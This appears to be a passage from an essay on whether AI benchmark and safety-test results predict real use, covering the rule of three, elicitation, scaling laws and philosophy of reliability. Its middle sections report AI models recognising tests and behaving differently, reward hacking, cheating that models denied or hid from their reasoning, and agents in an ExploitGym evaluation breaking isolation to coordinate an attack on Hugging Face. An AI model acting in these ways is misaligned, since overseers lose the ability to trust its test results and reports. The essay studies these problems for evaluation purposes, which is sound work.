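In METR's study, maintainers also reviewed 31 solutions that had failed the automated tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected valid work. Failing the tests therefore predicted rejection well, even though passing them predicted acceptance poorly. With only 27 tasks, the true rate of wrongly rejected work could be several times higher, and OpenAI's audit of harder tasks in the same benchmark found many tests that reject correct solutions. Still, a project that receives hundreds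 of changes from AI models could reasonably use such tests to decide which ones maintainers can skip.

The scores also predicted large improvements between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of the 95 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, and the share of work that maintainers would merge also rose sharply. The scores predicted small improvements less well. Claude Opus 4 passed on nine more tasks than 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work. Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed on only three more than Opus 4, but its code was noticeably better.

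The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* describes BankerToolBench, a set of 100 investment banking tasks, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet. About 500 current and former bankers took part, and a task would take a banker five hours on average. An AI grader checks each output against about 150 criteria that bankers wrote. It agreed with human reviewers 88.2% of the time, while two human reviewers agreed with each other 84.6% of the time.

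The AI grader also gave low marks. GPT-5.4, the best of nine models, failed nearly half the criteria and met every critical one on just 2% of tasks. When bankers judged the models' work as a whole, they considered none of it ready to send to a client. A bank that had read only the scores would have rightly decided not to send the work out unchecked. The grader probably succeeded because the bankers had specified in such detail what good work requires. This made it far less able to reward a pleasing style than a grader that only has to choose the better of two reports.

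Epoch's earlier set of tasks included making a basic chart, and Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable one on the first try most of the time. Epoch removed the task from the evaluation and now partly automates this kind of chart-making in its daily work. The test was almost identical to the daily work, with the same people judging the same kind of chart, so the test result was unlikely to mispredict how the model would perform in use.

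Most customers can't build a test from their own work for every task, so they rely on tests that resemble that work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three such benchmarks and expect progress on them to correlate with real usefulness. They don't expect a high score to mean a model can do a whole job, because the benchmark tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, while employees often have to work out what the task is.

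One of the three, the Remote Labor Index, uses real freelance projects, and a panel of judges decides whether a reasonable client would accept the result. Jones (2025) reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index appeared in October 2025. Jones also describes a survey from around the same time, in which 40% of 1,150 US workers said they had received poor AI-generated work in the past month that someone had to redo. The survey is consistent with the low score, although it covered different work and mostly people who were using AI themselves rather than leaving a whole project to it.

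In these cases, the scores were a good guide to results in use when the benchmark's task and standard were close to the real ones, or when people needed only a coarse judgement such as "not ready". They were a worse guide to how much of a model's work would be acceptable, or to which of two good models to choose.

### Late results and new models

For most uses of language models, outcomes take much longer to measure than for weather forecasts, which can be checked within days. The Oxford researchers finished collecting data in October 2024, but their study appeared in February 2026, by which time GPT-4o was no longer among the leading models. METR's study was quicker, but the newest model it included was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and METR warns that later models might give different results.

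A correlation found for one generation of models may also not hold for the next. Epoch tested an older pair of models from the same two companies only weeks before it tested the pair that differed by 17 points.

| Test | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's own work | 65% each | Fable ahead by 17 points |
| Epoch's index | Astra ahead | Roughly equal |
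| Artificial Analysis index | Equal at 53 | Equal at 62, or Fable ahead on its highest setting |

The figures in the last row are from a rival index by the company Artificial Analysis, and Mowshowitz reports the newer ones. From that index, a reader could have correctly predicted that the older pair would tie on Epoch's work. Epoch's own index put Astra ahead, according to a comparison by the software company Improvado. For the newer pair, a reader could not have predicted a gap as large as 17 points from either index. Anyone who trusted the Artificial Analysis index because of the older pair would have been misled within a month.

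The tie between the older pair depended partly on when the scores were taken. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, in *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, reports that Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index twice within a week in September 2026. Fable's lead shrank from five points to two and then to nothing, although neither model had changed. Anyone studying whether an index predicts outcomes has to record which version they used.

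Developers can also break a correlation by acting on it. METR found that maintainers would accept roughly half of the solutions that pass the tests, so a project might expect to accept 40% of the work of a model that scores 80%. But the share could be much lower if the developer had trained the model mainly to pass such tests, or much higher if the developer had trained it on maintainers' comments. METR also points out that maintainers may change their standards as AI models write and review more of the code, which could change the share they accept.

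Researchers can get results sooner by measuring an earlier outcome, but that outcome may be further from what people care about. METR's maintainers judged old bug reports and made hypothetical decisions, so the researchers didn't have to wait to see whether merged code would cause problems. An earlier METR study, published in 2025, measured how long programmers took to finish their work, which is closer to what an employer wants to know. Experienced open-source developers were slower when they used AI, at a time when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

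## Claims that a model will not do something

Customers mostly want to know what a model can do, but they may also need to know that an agent won't delete their files. Officials may want to be sure that a model can't help someone shut down a power station. Test results are much weaker evidence for claims like these than for claims about what a model can do.

One success may be enough to show that a model can do something, provided the model did not copy the answer from somewhere. If it finds a flaw in a program and security experts confirm it, the model can find such flaws at least sometimes, however often it fails elsewhere. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to do the task, or the tester may not have found the right way to ask. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can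 set a lower limit on a model's abilities but not an upper one.

A theory can set an upper limit. At sea level, no suction pump can raise water more than about 10.3 metres, because the pump only removes air from the pipe and atmospheric pressure pushes the water up. Engineers don't have to try every pump or worry that a more skilled operator will reach 12 metres. Nobody can calculate a comparable limit for a large language model.

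### The rule of three

A model may be perfectly able to delete files and still hardly ever do it, so a claim about what it will do is a claim about frequency. Suppose testers give an agent 3,000 tasks in which it could wrongly delete files, and it never does. If its failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

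(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model never fails in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 trials without a failure, the limit is 0.1%, much lower than the 2.5 percentage points that Hoeffding's inequality would give. A rate of 0.1% would still mean about 1,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the testers would need three million trials without a failure to bring the limit down to one in a million.

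The rule is familiar in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advised doctors and surgeons to remember it when they read reports of zero complications. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a hospital that puts low-risk heart patients in beds without continuous heart monitoring. If the first 100 patients come to no harm, the risk could still be as high as 3%.

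Repeated trials are often not independent. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* combined three trials in which fluoride varnish harmed no children, but many of the children received it several times. A child who tolerates the first treatment will probably tolerate the second. Since no child was harmed, the data couldn't show how strongly the results of one child's treatments were correlated, so the researchers calculated the upper limit on the risk of harm for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1.

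Testers of AI models have the same problem when they run each scenario several times. With m runs per scenario and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same scenario, n trials give about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If the 3,000 trials consist of ten runs of each of 300 scenarios, the limit is 0.1% for a correlation of 0, 0.55% for 0.5, and 1% for 1, which means the agent always does the same thing in the same scenario.

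The testers must also notice failures when they happen. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who find a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If a checking program detects only half of an agent's wrongful deletions, the upper limit on the rate of these deletions doubles.

The rule of three, like Hoeffding's inequality, applies only to conditions similar to those in the test. If the agent deletes files mainly when a disk is full, and no disk was full in the test, the 3,000 clean trials give no useful upper bound on the failure rate that customers will see. The rule also doesn't cover attackers, who choose their requests to make the agent fail. Without a theory that explains the agent, testers have to assume that the test drew out everything the agent can do, and that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

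### Drawing out the full ability

Barnett and Thiergart describe a case where the first assumption failed badly. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of hacking skill, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. Researchers on another project, Naptime, then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. The 5% score was accurate for the original set-up, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the model couldn't exploit most of these flaws.

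Testers call drawing out a model's abilities *elicitation*. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out what developers would have to show to claim that a system cannot cause unacceptable harm. A red team, whose members act as attackers, works out how the system could cause such harm, then designs simpler tasks that any system capable of that harm could also do. The system must fail these tasks even after developers have fine-tuned it to do them. The developers also need reasons to think that fine-tuning reliably elicits the relevant abilities, that the system will not gain them as it learns or as people modify it, and that the red team is about as inventive as real attackers.

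A test can show directly that the system failed the tasks, but the premise about fine-tuning is harder to support. Developers could train a model to hide an ability it is known to have, then see whether fine-tuning brings it back. That would be useful evidence about abilities people already have examples of. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can fine-tune a model to reveal a kind of attack no human has thought of, because there are no examples to train it on.

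When the concern is misuse by people, testers only need to find more of what a model could do than attackers will, not all of it. A company that keeps its model's weights secret can give its testers advantages over attackers, such as access to a version without safety training. If it publishes the weights, attackers can fine-tune the model too, and can keep trying for years as supporting software improves.

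Barnett and Thiergart also say that failure to elicit an ability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. This is right about a first attempt with basic tools, like the one that produced the 5%. But it seems too pessimistic when several skilled teams still fail after months of work, just as the 160 failed submissions to the Fragile Families Challenge were stronger evidence than one would have been. However, there is no agreed way to tell when testers have tried hard enough.

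### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Physical systems can break the second assumption too. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests. The emission controls worked fully during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

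Engineers understand diesel engines and could have calculated the emissions for any settings, but that didn't help regulators who didn't know that the software changed the settings outside the laboratory. Repeating the laboratory test would only have produced more clean results. By the rule of three, these would have kept lowering the estimated upper limit on the failure rate, even though the true rate was very high. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions while driving the cars on ordinary roads.

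Programmers wrote Volkswagen's software, so investigators who suspected a switch could look for it in the code. Training could produce a similar switch in a neural network without anyone intending it, and nobody can yet rule that out by reading the weights.

### Models that recognise tests

Language models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 746 records of tests and real conversations to 12 models and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, the models would pick out the test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. Because the researchers asked directly, these figures are closer to an upper limit than to how often a model would notice a test without a prompt. However, using a fixed set of questions understated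 some models' ability by up to 8 points.

A model may also process benchmark questions and ordinary requests differently without any sign of this in its answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) partly separated the two using the internal values of six open models. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty benchmark contained no sign that it had recognised a test. Some of the internal difference may only reflect the unusual style of benchmark questions, but a tester who relied on the written answers would have missed it.

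Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested refused more requests and got higher safety scores. It also cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed its willingness to help with harmful requests. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which mentioning a test made little difference to models' behaviour.

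A model may also behave worse in a test than in use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November study by OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They compared how six models behaved in a test of whether an agent respects warnings and in similar programming work for real users. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, though the exact gaps are uncertain because the work only roughly matched the test. Models respected the warning 61.3% of the time when their written reasoning correctly identified the test's purpose, but 22.8% of the time when it concluded that the test was about resisting malicious instructions. In the second case, they presumably took the warning for one of those instructions. Researchers therefore cannot correct for test recognition by assuming that models always behave better when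 they notice a test.

The effect can also differ between models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude models often cheated and added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1's cheating rate fell only from 57% to 53%, while Fable 5.2's fell from 34% to 7%. The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, a clean result for Fable 5.2 on an obvious test is weaker evidence than the same result for Fable 5.1.

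Anthropic's own figures also support this. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of the company's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 showed signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the results. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to assess another model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model so often mentioned being tested.

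Developers are trying to make tests more realistic. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic now bases some scenarios on records of real internal work. This should help, but OpenAI has warned, according to Infobae, that a scenario that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

### High scores by a forbidden route

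A successful result can be unsound if the model cheated. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting faults in the scoring instead of solving the problem. When asked, the same models disavowed such strategies, so the cheating was not simply a misunderstanding of what users wanted.

It isn't always obvious what counts as cheating, since good programmers look things up. NIST offers a useful criterion, which is that a solution is contaminated if the agent used information that would not be available in the realistic setting the test imitates. For example, an agent fixing a new bug may read the manual, but not a fix for that bug that was published later.

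The most serious known case happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing agents on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated on a message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the three investigators, says that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every task. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the results.

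A high score from those runs would not have been evidence that the agents could solve ExploitGym's tasks as intended. But the attack was a valid success, and one was enough to show that agents like these can break into a real company's systems, although no benchmark had been set up to measure that ability.

Cheating is common in less dramatic tests too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking tasks with rules about what they may attack. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model examined for cheating tried it at least some of the time, and more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. Asking the models was unreliable because they often didn't admit to cheating or described it as allowed, and their written reasoning often left it out. AISI staff read the records of all published tests by hand and, as far as they know, no successful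 cheating has affected the results. This is another report of zero events, so its reliability depends on how well the staff can spot cheating.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for many models across 25 scenarios. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives these figures:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
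| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

If Gemini 3.8 Flash and Astra get the same score on a benchmark that allows similar shortcuts, the score is much weaker evidence of Gemini's ability than of Astra's. Even Astra's lower rate of cheating is not negligible, because agents get many chances to cheat in a day's work, as Gray Swan argues in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. At 0.8% per chance, an agent with 100 independent chances has a 55% probability of cheating at least once.

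Fable 5.2 may cheat more in use than in Gray Swan's scenarios if it recognised them as tests, though nobody has shown that it did. There were only 25 scenarios, and repeating them adds less information than running new ones would. Safety benchmarks often agree poorly with one another, so a low cheating rate is little reason to expect a model to behave well in other ways.

### Decisions based on clean results

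Clean results for AI models can be useful if the people who report them state the conditions. Similarly, a drug trial in which 3,000 patients came to no harm helps doctors decide what to prescribe, even though it cannot rule out rare side effects. Saying "The agent does not delete files" goes too far, but evaluators could report that it wrongly deleted nothing in ten runs of each of 300 office tasks, that people checked every run, and that nobody tried to provoke it. A customer can then compare those conditions with its own and see that a failure rate of up to 1% remains possible.

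Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a failure would do. A firm with daily backups may accept it, but a hospital that plans to give the agent the only copy of its records should not. Comparisons between models can also hold even when the exact figures are quite uncertain. Gemini 3.8 Flash would be a better choice than Astra for work that nobody checks only if test recognition had distorted Gray Swan's results enormously.

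Once people are using a model, its developer can watch for failures in real use. Suppose a monitoring program catches 80% of wrongful deletions and reports none in the first million uses. If the uses are independent, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3.75 in a million, and this estimate doesn't depend on a test resembling real use. Developers can also improve their monitors. OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which a model had taken unwanted actions inside the company. A new monitor caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low in severity.

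Monitoring helps most when people can undo the damage or stop it early. It would do little good after a model had helped someone make a biological weapon, so a developer has to judge that risk before release, when it has only test results and other indirect evidence. Business Standard reports that Anthropic intends to keep several parallel arguments for safety instead of relying on behavioural tests alone. Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic. They think tests can help assess misuse when testers are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities, but they don't think current testing meets that condition.

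## Whether a record of success can replace an explanation

Some drugs work although nobody knows how. Doctors prescribe them because patients in trials got better, and few people think this is unreasonable. If a record of success is enough for a drug, it might also be enough for a language model, and the lack of a theory would matter less than it seems. Statisticians and philosophers were arguing about this before large language models existed.

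### Breiman's two cultures

In the mid-1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency was checking thousands of compounds a year for toxicity and did not have enough chemists. It wanted a program to detect chlorine from a compound's mass spectrum, a record of the weights of the fragments the compound breaks into. The statistician Leo Breiman, then a consultant, had the spectra of 30,000 compounds of known structure. He used 25,000 of them to build a decision tree, which classifies a compound through a series of yes-or-no questions, and tested it on the other 5,000. The tree was right 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without.

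When Breiman described the method to a prominent statistician, the statistician first asked, "What's the model for the data?" *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) treats this question as typical of the profession. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians began by assuming a formula for how nature had produced the data. The other 2%, including him, treated that process as unknown, looked for any procedure that predicted well, and judged it by its accuracy on a test set.

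Breiman's best argument is that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30 for a linear regression. Usually, many of the resulting models have an error within 1% of the lowest, and each implies that different variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting points and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. A statistician who uses one well-fitting model to explain nature may therefore have happened to pick one of many that fit about as well.

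Test scores have this problem too. Networks that do equally well on a test set can disagree on other data, just as the pendulum formula and the constant disagreed once the string was longer. Breiman accepts that the theory behind his approach assumes the data are drawn independently from a single distribution. For the chlorine tree, the population was compounds like those in the database, and the random split gave a fair sample of it. In another project, he tried to forecast ozone in Los Angeles, using five years of readings to build the model and the next two to test it. Here the population was future days in the same city. The forecasts gave too many false alarms, and Breiman called the project a failure.

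In a comment printed with Breiman's article, the statistician David Cox accepts that an unexplained predictor may be best when new cases are much like the old ones, as in flood forecasting. But people often want predictions for quite different conditions. One of Cox's examples is how much cancer there would be in the United States if doctors used X-rays 10% less. No test set has data from that situation, and Cox thinks such predictions become "more and more tentative" without some understanding of the underlying process.

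### Computational reliabilism

The philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory of process reliabilism might justify Breiman's practice. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. One good cup may be luck, but if the machine is reliable, the next cup will probably be good too.

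Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this to computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to check. Under their view, computational reliabilism, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Unlike Goldman, they require someone to show that the process is reliable. They list four sources of evidence for this, the strongest being verification and validation. Another is robustness, meaning that differently built models give the same result. For example, two very different simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, though they differed by 5% to 10% on how many people it would affect. The other two are the past successes and failures of the techniques, and expert knowledge, which is weak on its own.

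A language model has less of this support. It solves no stated equations, so verification can show little more than that the software runs the network correctly. Agreement among models is weaker evidence when they learned from much the same web pages. That leaves mainly validation, the record of past use and the judgement of experts. Durán and Formanek also want evidence that these sources are themselves reliable, and they admit they can't say where this chain of evidence ends.

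Durán has since extended the account to machine learning, and does not think accuracy is enough. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 ID photographs to tell convicted or wanted people from people with no convictions. Given one photograph of each kind, it would give the right one the higher score about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had probably found a real difference between the two sets of photographs.

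Durán objects that what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and that a person's face doesn't justify believing they are a criminal. The network could also score well by detecting a difference between the sets of photographs, for example if people smiled more in one set than in the other. Durán therefore asks for evidence that a program's concepts fit the relevant science, and that other people have tested and debated its results. This again requires theory, at least of the subject being studied.

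Duede is stricter, arguing that accuracy on held-out data gives a network's outputs some support, but usually less than a scientific discipline demands. But Duede sees no problem when scientists use a network only to find ideas that they then justify in another way. For example, mathematicians who suspected a link between the geometry and the algebra of knots trained a network to predict an algebraic property from geometric ones. It was right 78% of the time, against 25% by chance, and further analysis showed that three geometric quantities mattered most. The mathematicians used these to form a conjecture, which they refined and proved. Because there is a proof, nobody has to trust the network to accept the theorem, but few requests to a language model allow such a check.

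### What a drug trial has that a benchmark lacks

Danish psychiatrists published a controlled trial of lithium for mania in 1954. Doctors still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder, although researchers have not settled how it steadies mood.

Researchers running a trial like this specify who may take part, by diagnosis, age and health, and what dose they will get. They can also measure the outcome that matters, such as whether patients have fewer episodes of mania. But the patients are seldom a random sample of everyone who will later take the drug, so doctors have to assume that later patients will respond in much the same way.

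Physiology supports that assumption and helps show where it fails. The kidneys remove lithium from the body but retain more of it when a person is short of sodium. In the late 1940s some Americans on low-sodium diets used lithium chloride in place of table salt, and several died of poisoning. Doctors now check patients' kidneys and measure the lithium in their blood. They can't fully explain the drug's effect on mood, but they know a good deal about its other effects on the body.

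The Oxford study of medical advice was close to a drug trial because it used random assignment. Most benchmarks lack a defined population and don't measure the outcome that users want. There is also no counterpart to physiology for AI models that would let users work out which new requests resemble the tested ones.

Testing a model for a narrow use can come closer to a drug trial. A hospital that tests a model on a sample of its own discharge letters knows which population the results describe, and if its doctors check the model's summaries, it also has an outcome to measure. Even so, a supplier may replace a language model within months, whereas a drug stays the same molecule for decades.

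### Reliable over which cases?

*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) puts the reliabilist's idea in terms of test scores, equating the chance that a model gives someone a true belief with the model's accuracy "over the relevant set of situations". Somebody has to choose that set, which raises what philosophers call the reference-class problem. Hans Reichenbach pointed out in 1949 that a single event belongs to many classes, and that its probability may differ from one class to another.

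Suppose the hospital wants to know how likely the model is to summarise one particular letter correctly. The letter comes from the heart clinic and changes the dose of a drug. The hospital's test might have given these results, with margins from Hoeffding's inequality:

| Class of letters | Number tested | Summaries correct | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All letters | 1,000 | 96% | 4.3 points |
| Letters from the heart clinic | 100 | 88% | 13.6 points |
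| Heart clinic letters that change a dose | 10 | 70% | 43 points |

The last class resembles the letter most, but its ten cases are too few for a useful estimate. The first class gives a precise figure that may not apply to the letter. Doctors who prescribe lithium know from physiology that kidney function matters and eye colour almost certainly doesn't. The hospital has no such knowledge of the model, so it has to guess which features of a letter matter, or test more letters of each kind.

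Philosophers disagree about how serious the problem is. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) cites Alan Hájek's argument that basically every interpretation of probability faces some version of it. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) treats probabilities as human constructions and denies that the problem is real. The hospital still has to choose a figure, and the choice can have consequences. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, though reports suggest that IBM exaggerated it. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched those of local doctors. Durán concludes that a program may be reliable only locally.

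*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) describes a similar failure in cosmology. A neural network could estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within 10% from a single galaxy. But a network trained on one family of simulations failed on galaxies from another, and nobody could easily tell why.

Doboszewski and Elder allow astronomers to use opaque methods, but ask that the training data cover a wide range of physical possibilities and that researchers keep track of possible biases. Astronomers should first try a method on questions that other methods have already answered, and its results on new questions should agree with independent evidence. They could then use a neural network to monitor a black hole they have already imaged, but would need other methods to confirm a much sharper image. Users of language models can follow the same policy by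 leaving a model unsupervised only on the kinds of work where they have already checked it.

### How theory enters the reading of a test

A model that answers every question in a test correctly has the same record as a table that stores those questions and answers, though the table would be useless for anything else. The test results alone can't show that a leading language model is more than such a table. People rule this out because of what they believe about how the model was trained.

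Good results on safety tests raise the same difficulty, because a model might recognise tests and behave well only in them. Researchers disagree about how likely training is to produce such a model, so they also disagree about what good results show.

New questions, written after training, would expose the table at once, but they would expose the model that recognises tests only if it failed to recognise them as a test. Experiments can therefore settle some of these disagreements without a theory of the model. The hardest to settle are about whether a model behaves differently outside the test.

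Konigsberg's *Beyond Behavior* (2026) applies a similar argument to reasoning. A model could have produced a given output by, for example, working through the steps, recalling a similar problem, or exploiting a quirk in the format, and a score records only the output. Konigsberg compares AI testing to behaviourism, the school of psychology that for about half a century accepted only observable behaviour as evidence. He thinks better benchmarks of the same type cannot solve the problem, and wants researchers to study how models reach their answers, as interpretability researchers have done for small networks.

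One of Konigsberg's own examples suggests that this is too pessimistic. In 1971 the psychologists Shepard and Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same object at different angles. Each extra 60 degrees added about a second to the response time, as if people were turning the object in their minds. The psychologists could learn about the process from behaviour, in this case response times, because different hypotheses about it predicted different times. Konigsberg suggests a similar test for language models, comparing problems that have a familiar structure and new content with problems that have a new structure and familiar content. A benchmark could include both, so the limit he describes applies much less to a well-designed set of comparisons than to a single score.

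*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) argues that designing a benchmark already involves theoretical assumptions. Designers who measure learning by how many attempts a system needs to reach a target score assume that learning is improvement on set tasks. Developers then build systems that do well on this measure, and eventually people in the field treat it as the definition of learning.

Kalaitzidis proposes an audit to prevent this. The auditor states the claimed ability, identifies the theory behind it, and works out what a system needs to have it. The benchmark fails if a system without those features could pass. This is too strict for many purposes. A stored table of answers could pass any fixed test, so the audit could reject all of them, and a hospital may not care how a model produces accurate summaries. But Kalaitzidis also says researchers should reject the audit if ordinary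 benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions at least as well as benchmarks designed through it. Testing this would be more informative than further argument about what learning is.

Freiesleben and Zezulka take a position between Breiman and these critics, since in their scheme only the steps beyond generalisation need much theory. Termine, Ratti and Facchini make a related distinction in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, where they argue that people can build a machine-learning model with no theory of its subject, but scientists need one to use it. Breiman used knowledge of the subject even in building the chlorine tree, as he looked into the signs of chlorine in mass spectra before designing its set of 1,500 possible questions.

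### Sullivan on the link between model and world

The philosopher Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), argues that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a model is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's opacity. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence *link uncertainty*. One of Sullivan's examples is a network that detects skin cancer in photographs. Dermatologists already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the network can add to what they understand. Another network guessed people's sexual orientation from their faces. There is little independent evidence for such a link, so the network's accuracy would explain very little even if someone could interpret every weight. Wu and Zhang's network has the same problem.

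This seems right about understanding, but it doesn't settle whether to trust a particular prediction. A well-supported link between moles and cancer does not guarantee that the network relies on it. The network might instead have learned to detect the rulers that doctors often place beside suspicious moles. Sullivan's argument also helps less with general-purpose language models, because when someone asks for advice on a difficult letter, there is no single phenomenon for researchers to connect the model to.

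### Scaling laws as a partial substitute

Researchers do know one kind of regularity that lets them predict some things about a language model before they build it. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a scaling law of this form:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. L is the average loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. E is the part of the loss that no increase in size or data removes, and the researchers estimate it and the other constants from many training runs. With their published values, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94 for a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and about 1.81 for a model with ten times as many of both. The first model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely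 tokens, and the second as someone choosing among six.

Scaling laws can extrapolate far beyond the models they were fitted to. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes an accurate prediction of the model's final loss from smaller models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. But a scaling law is itself a record of success, closer to Kepler's description of planetary orbits as ellipses than to Newton's explanation of them by forces. It too has a reference class, which is models built by a similar method and tested on similar text.

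The average loss is a much poorer guide to particular abilities. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and one mistake makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will solve about 1% of such problems. At 90% it will solve 12%, and at 99% it will solve 82%. Steady improvement on each step can therefore look as if a new ability has suddenly appeared. Developers could predict the jump if they knew how accuracy on each step would improve, but the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and such steps may make up very little of that text.

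OpenAI managed to predict GPT-4's success rate on some programming problems. On another task, which tests whether a model judges a bet by the odds at the time rather than by how it turned out, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers still often find new capabilities hard to predict. Much of recent models' ability comes from further training after they have learned to predict text, and from longer reasoning before they answer. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula covers neither. A developer may therefore be able to forecast a planned model's average loss closely, but would still have to test the finished model to find out whether it can audit a company's accounts.
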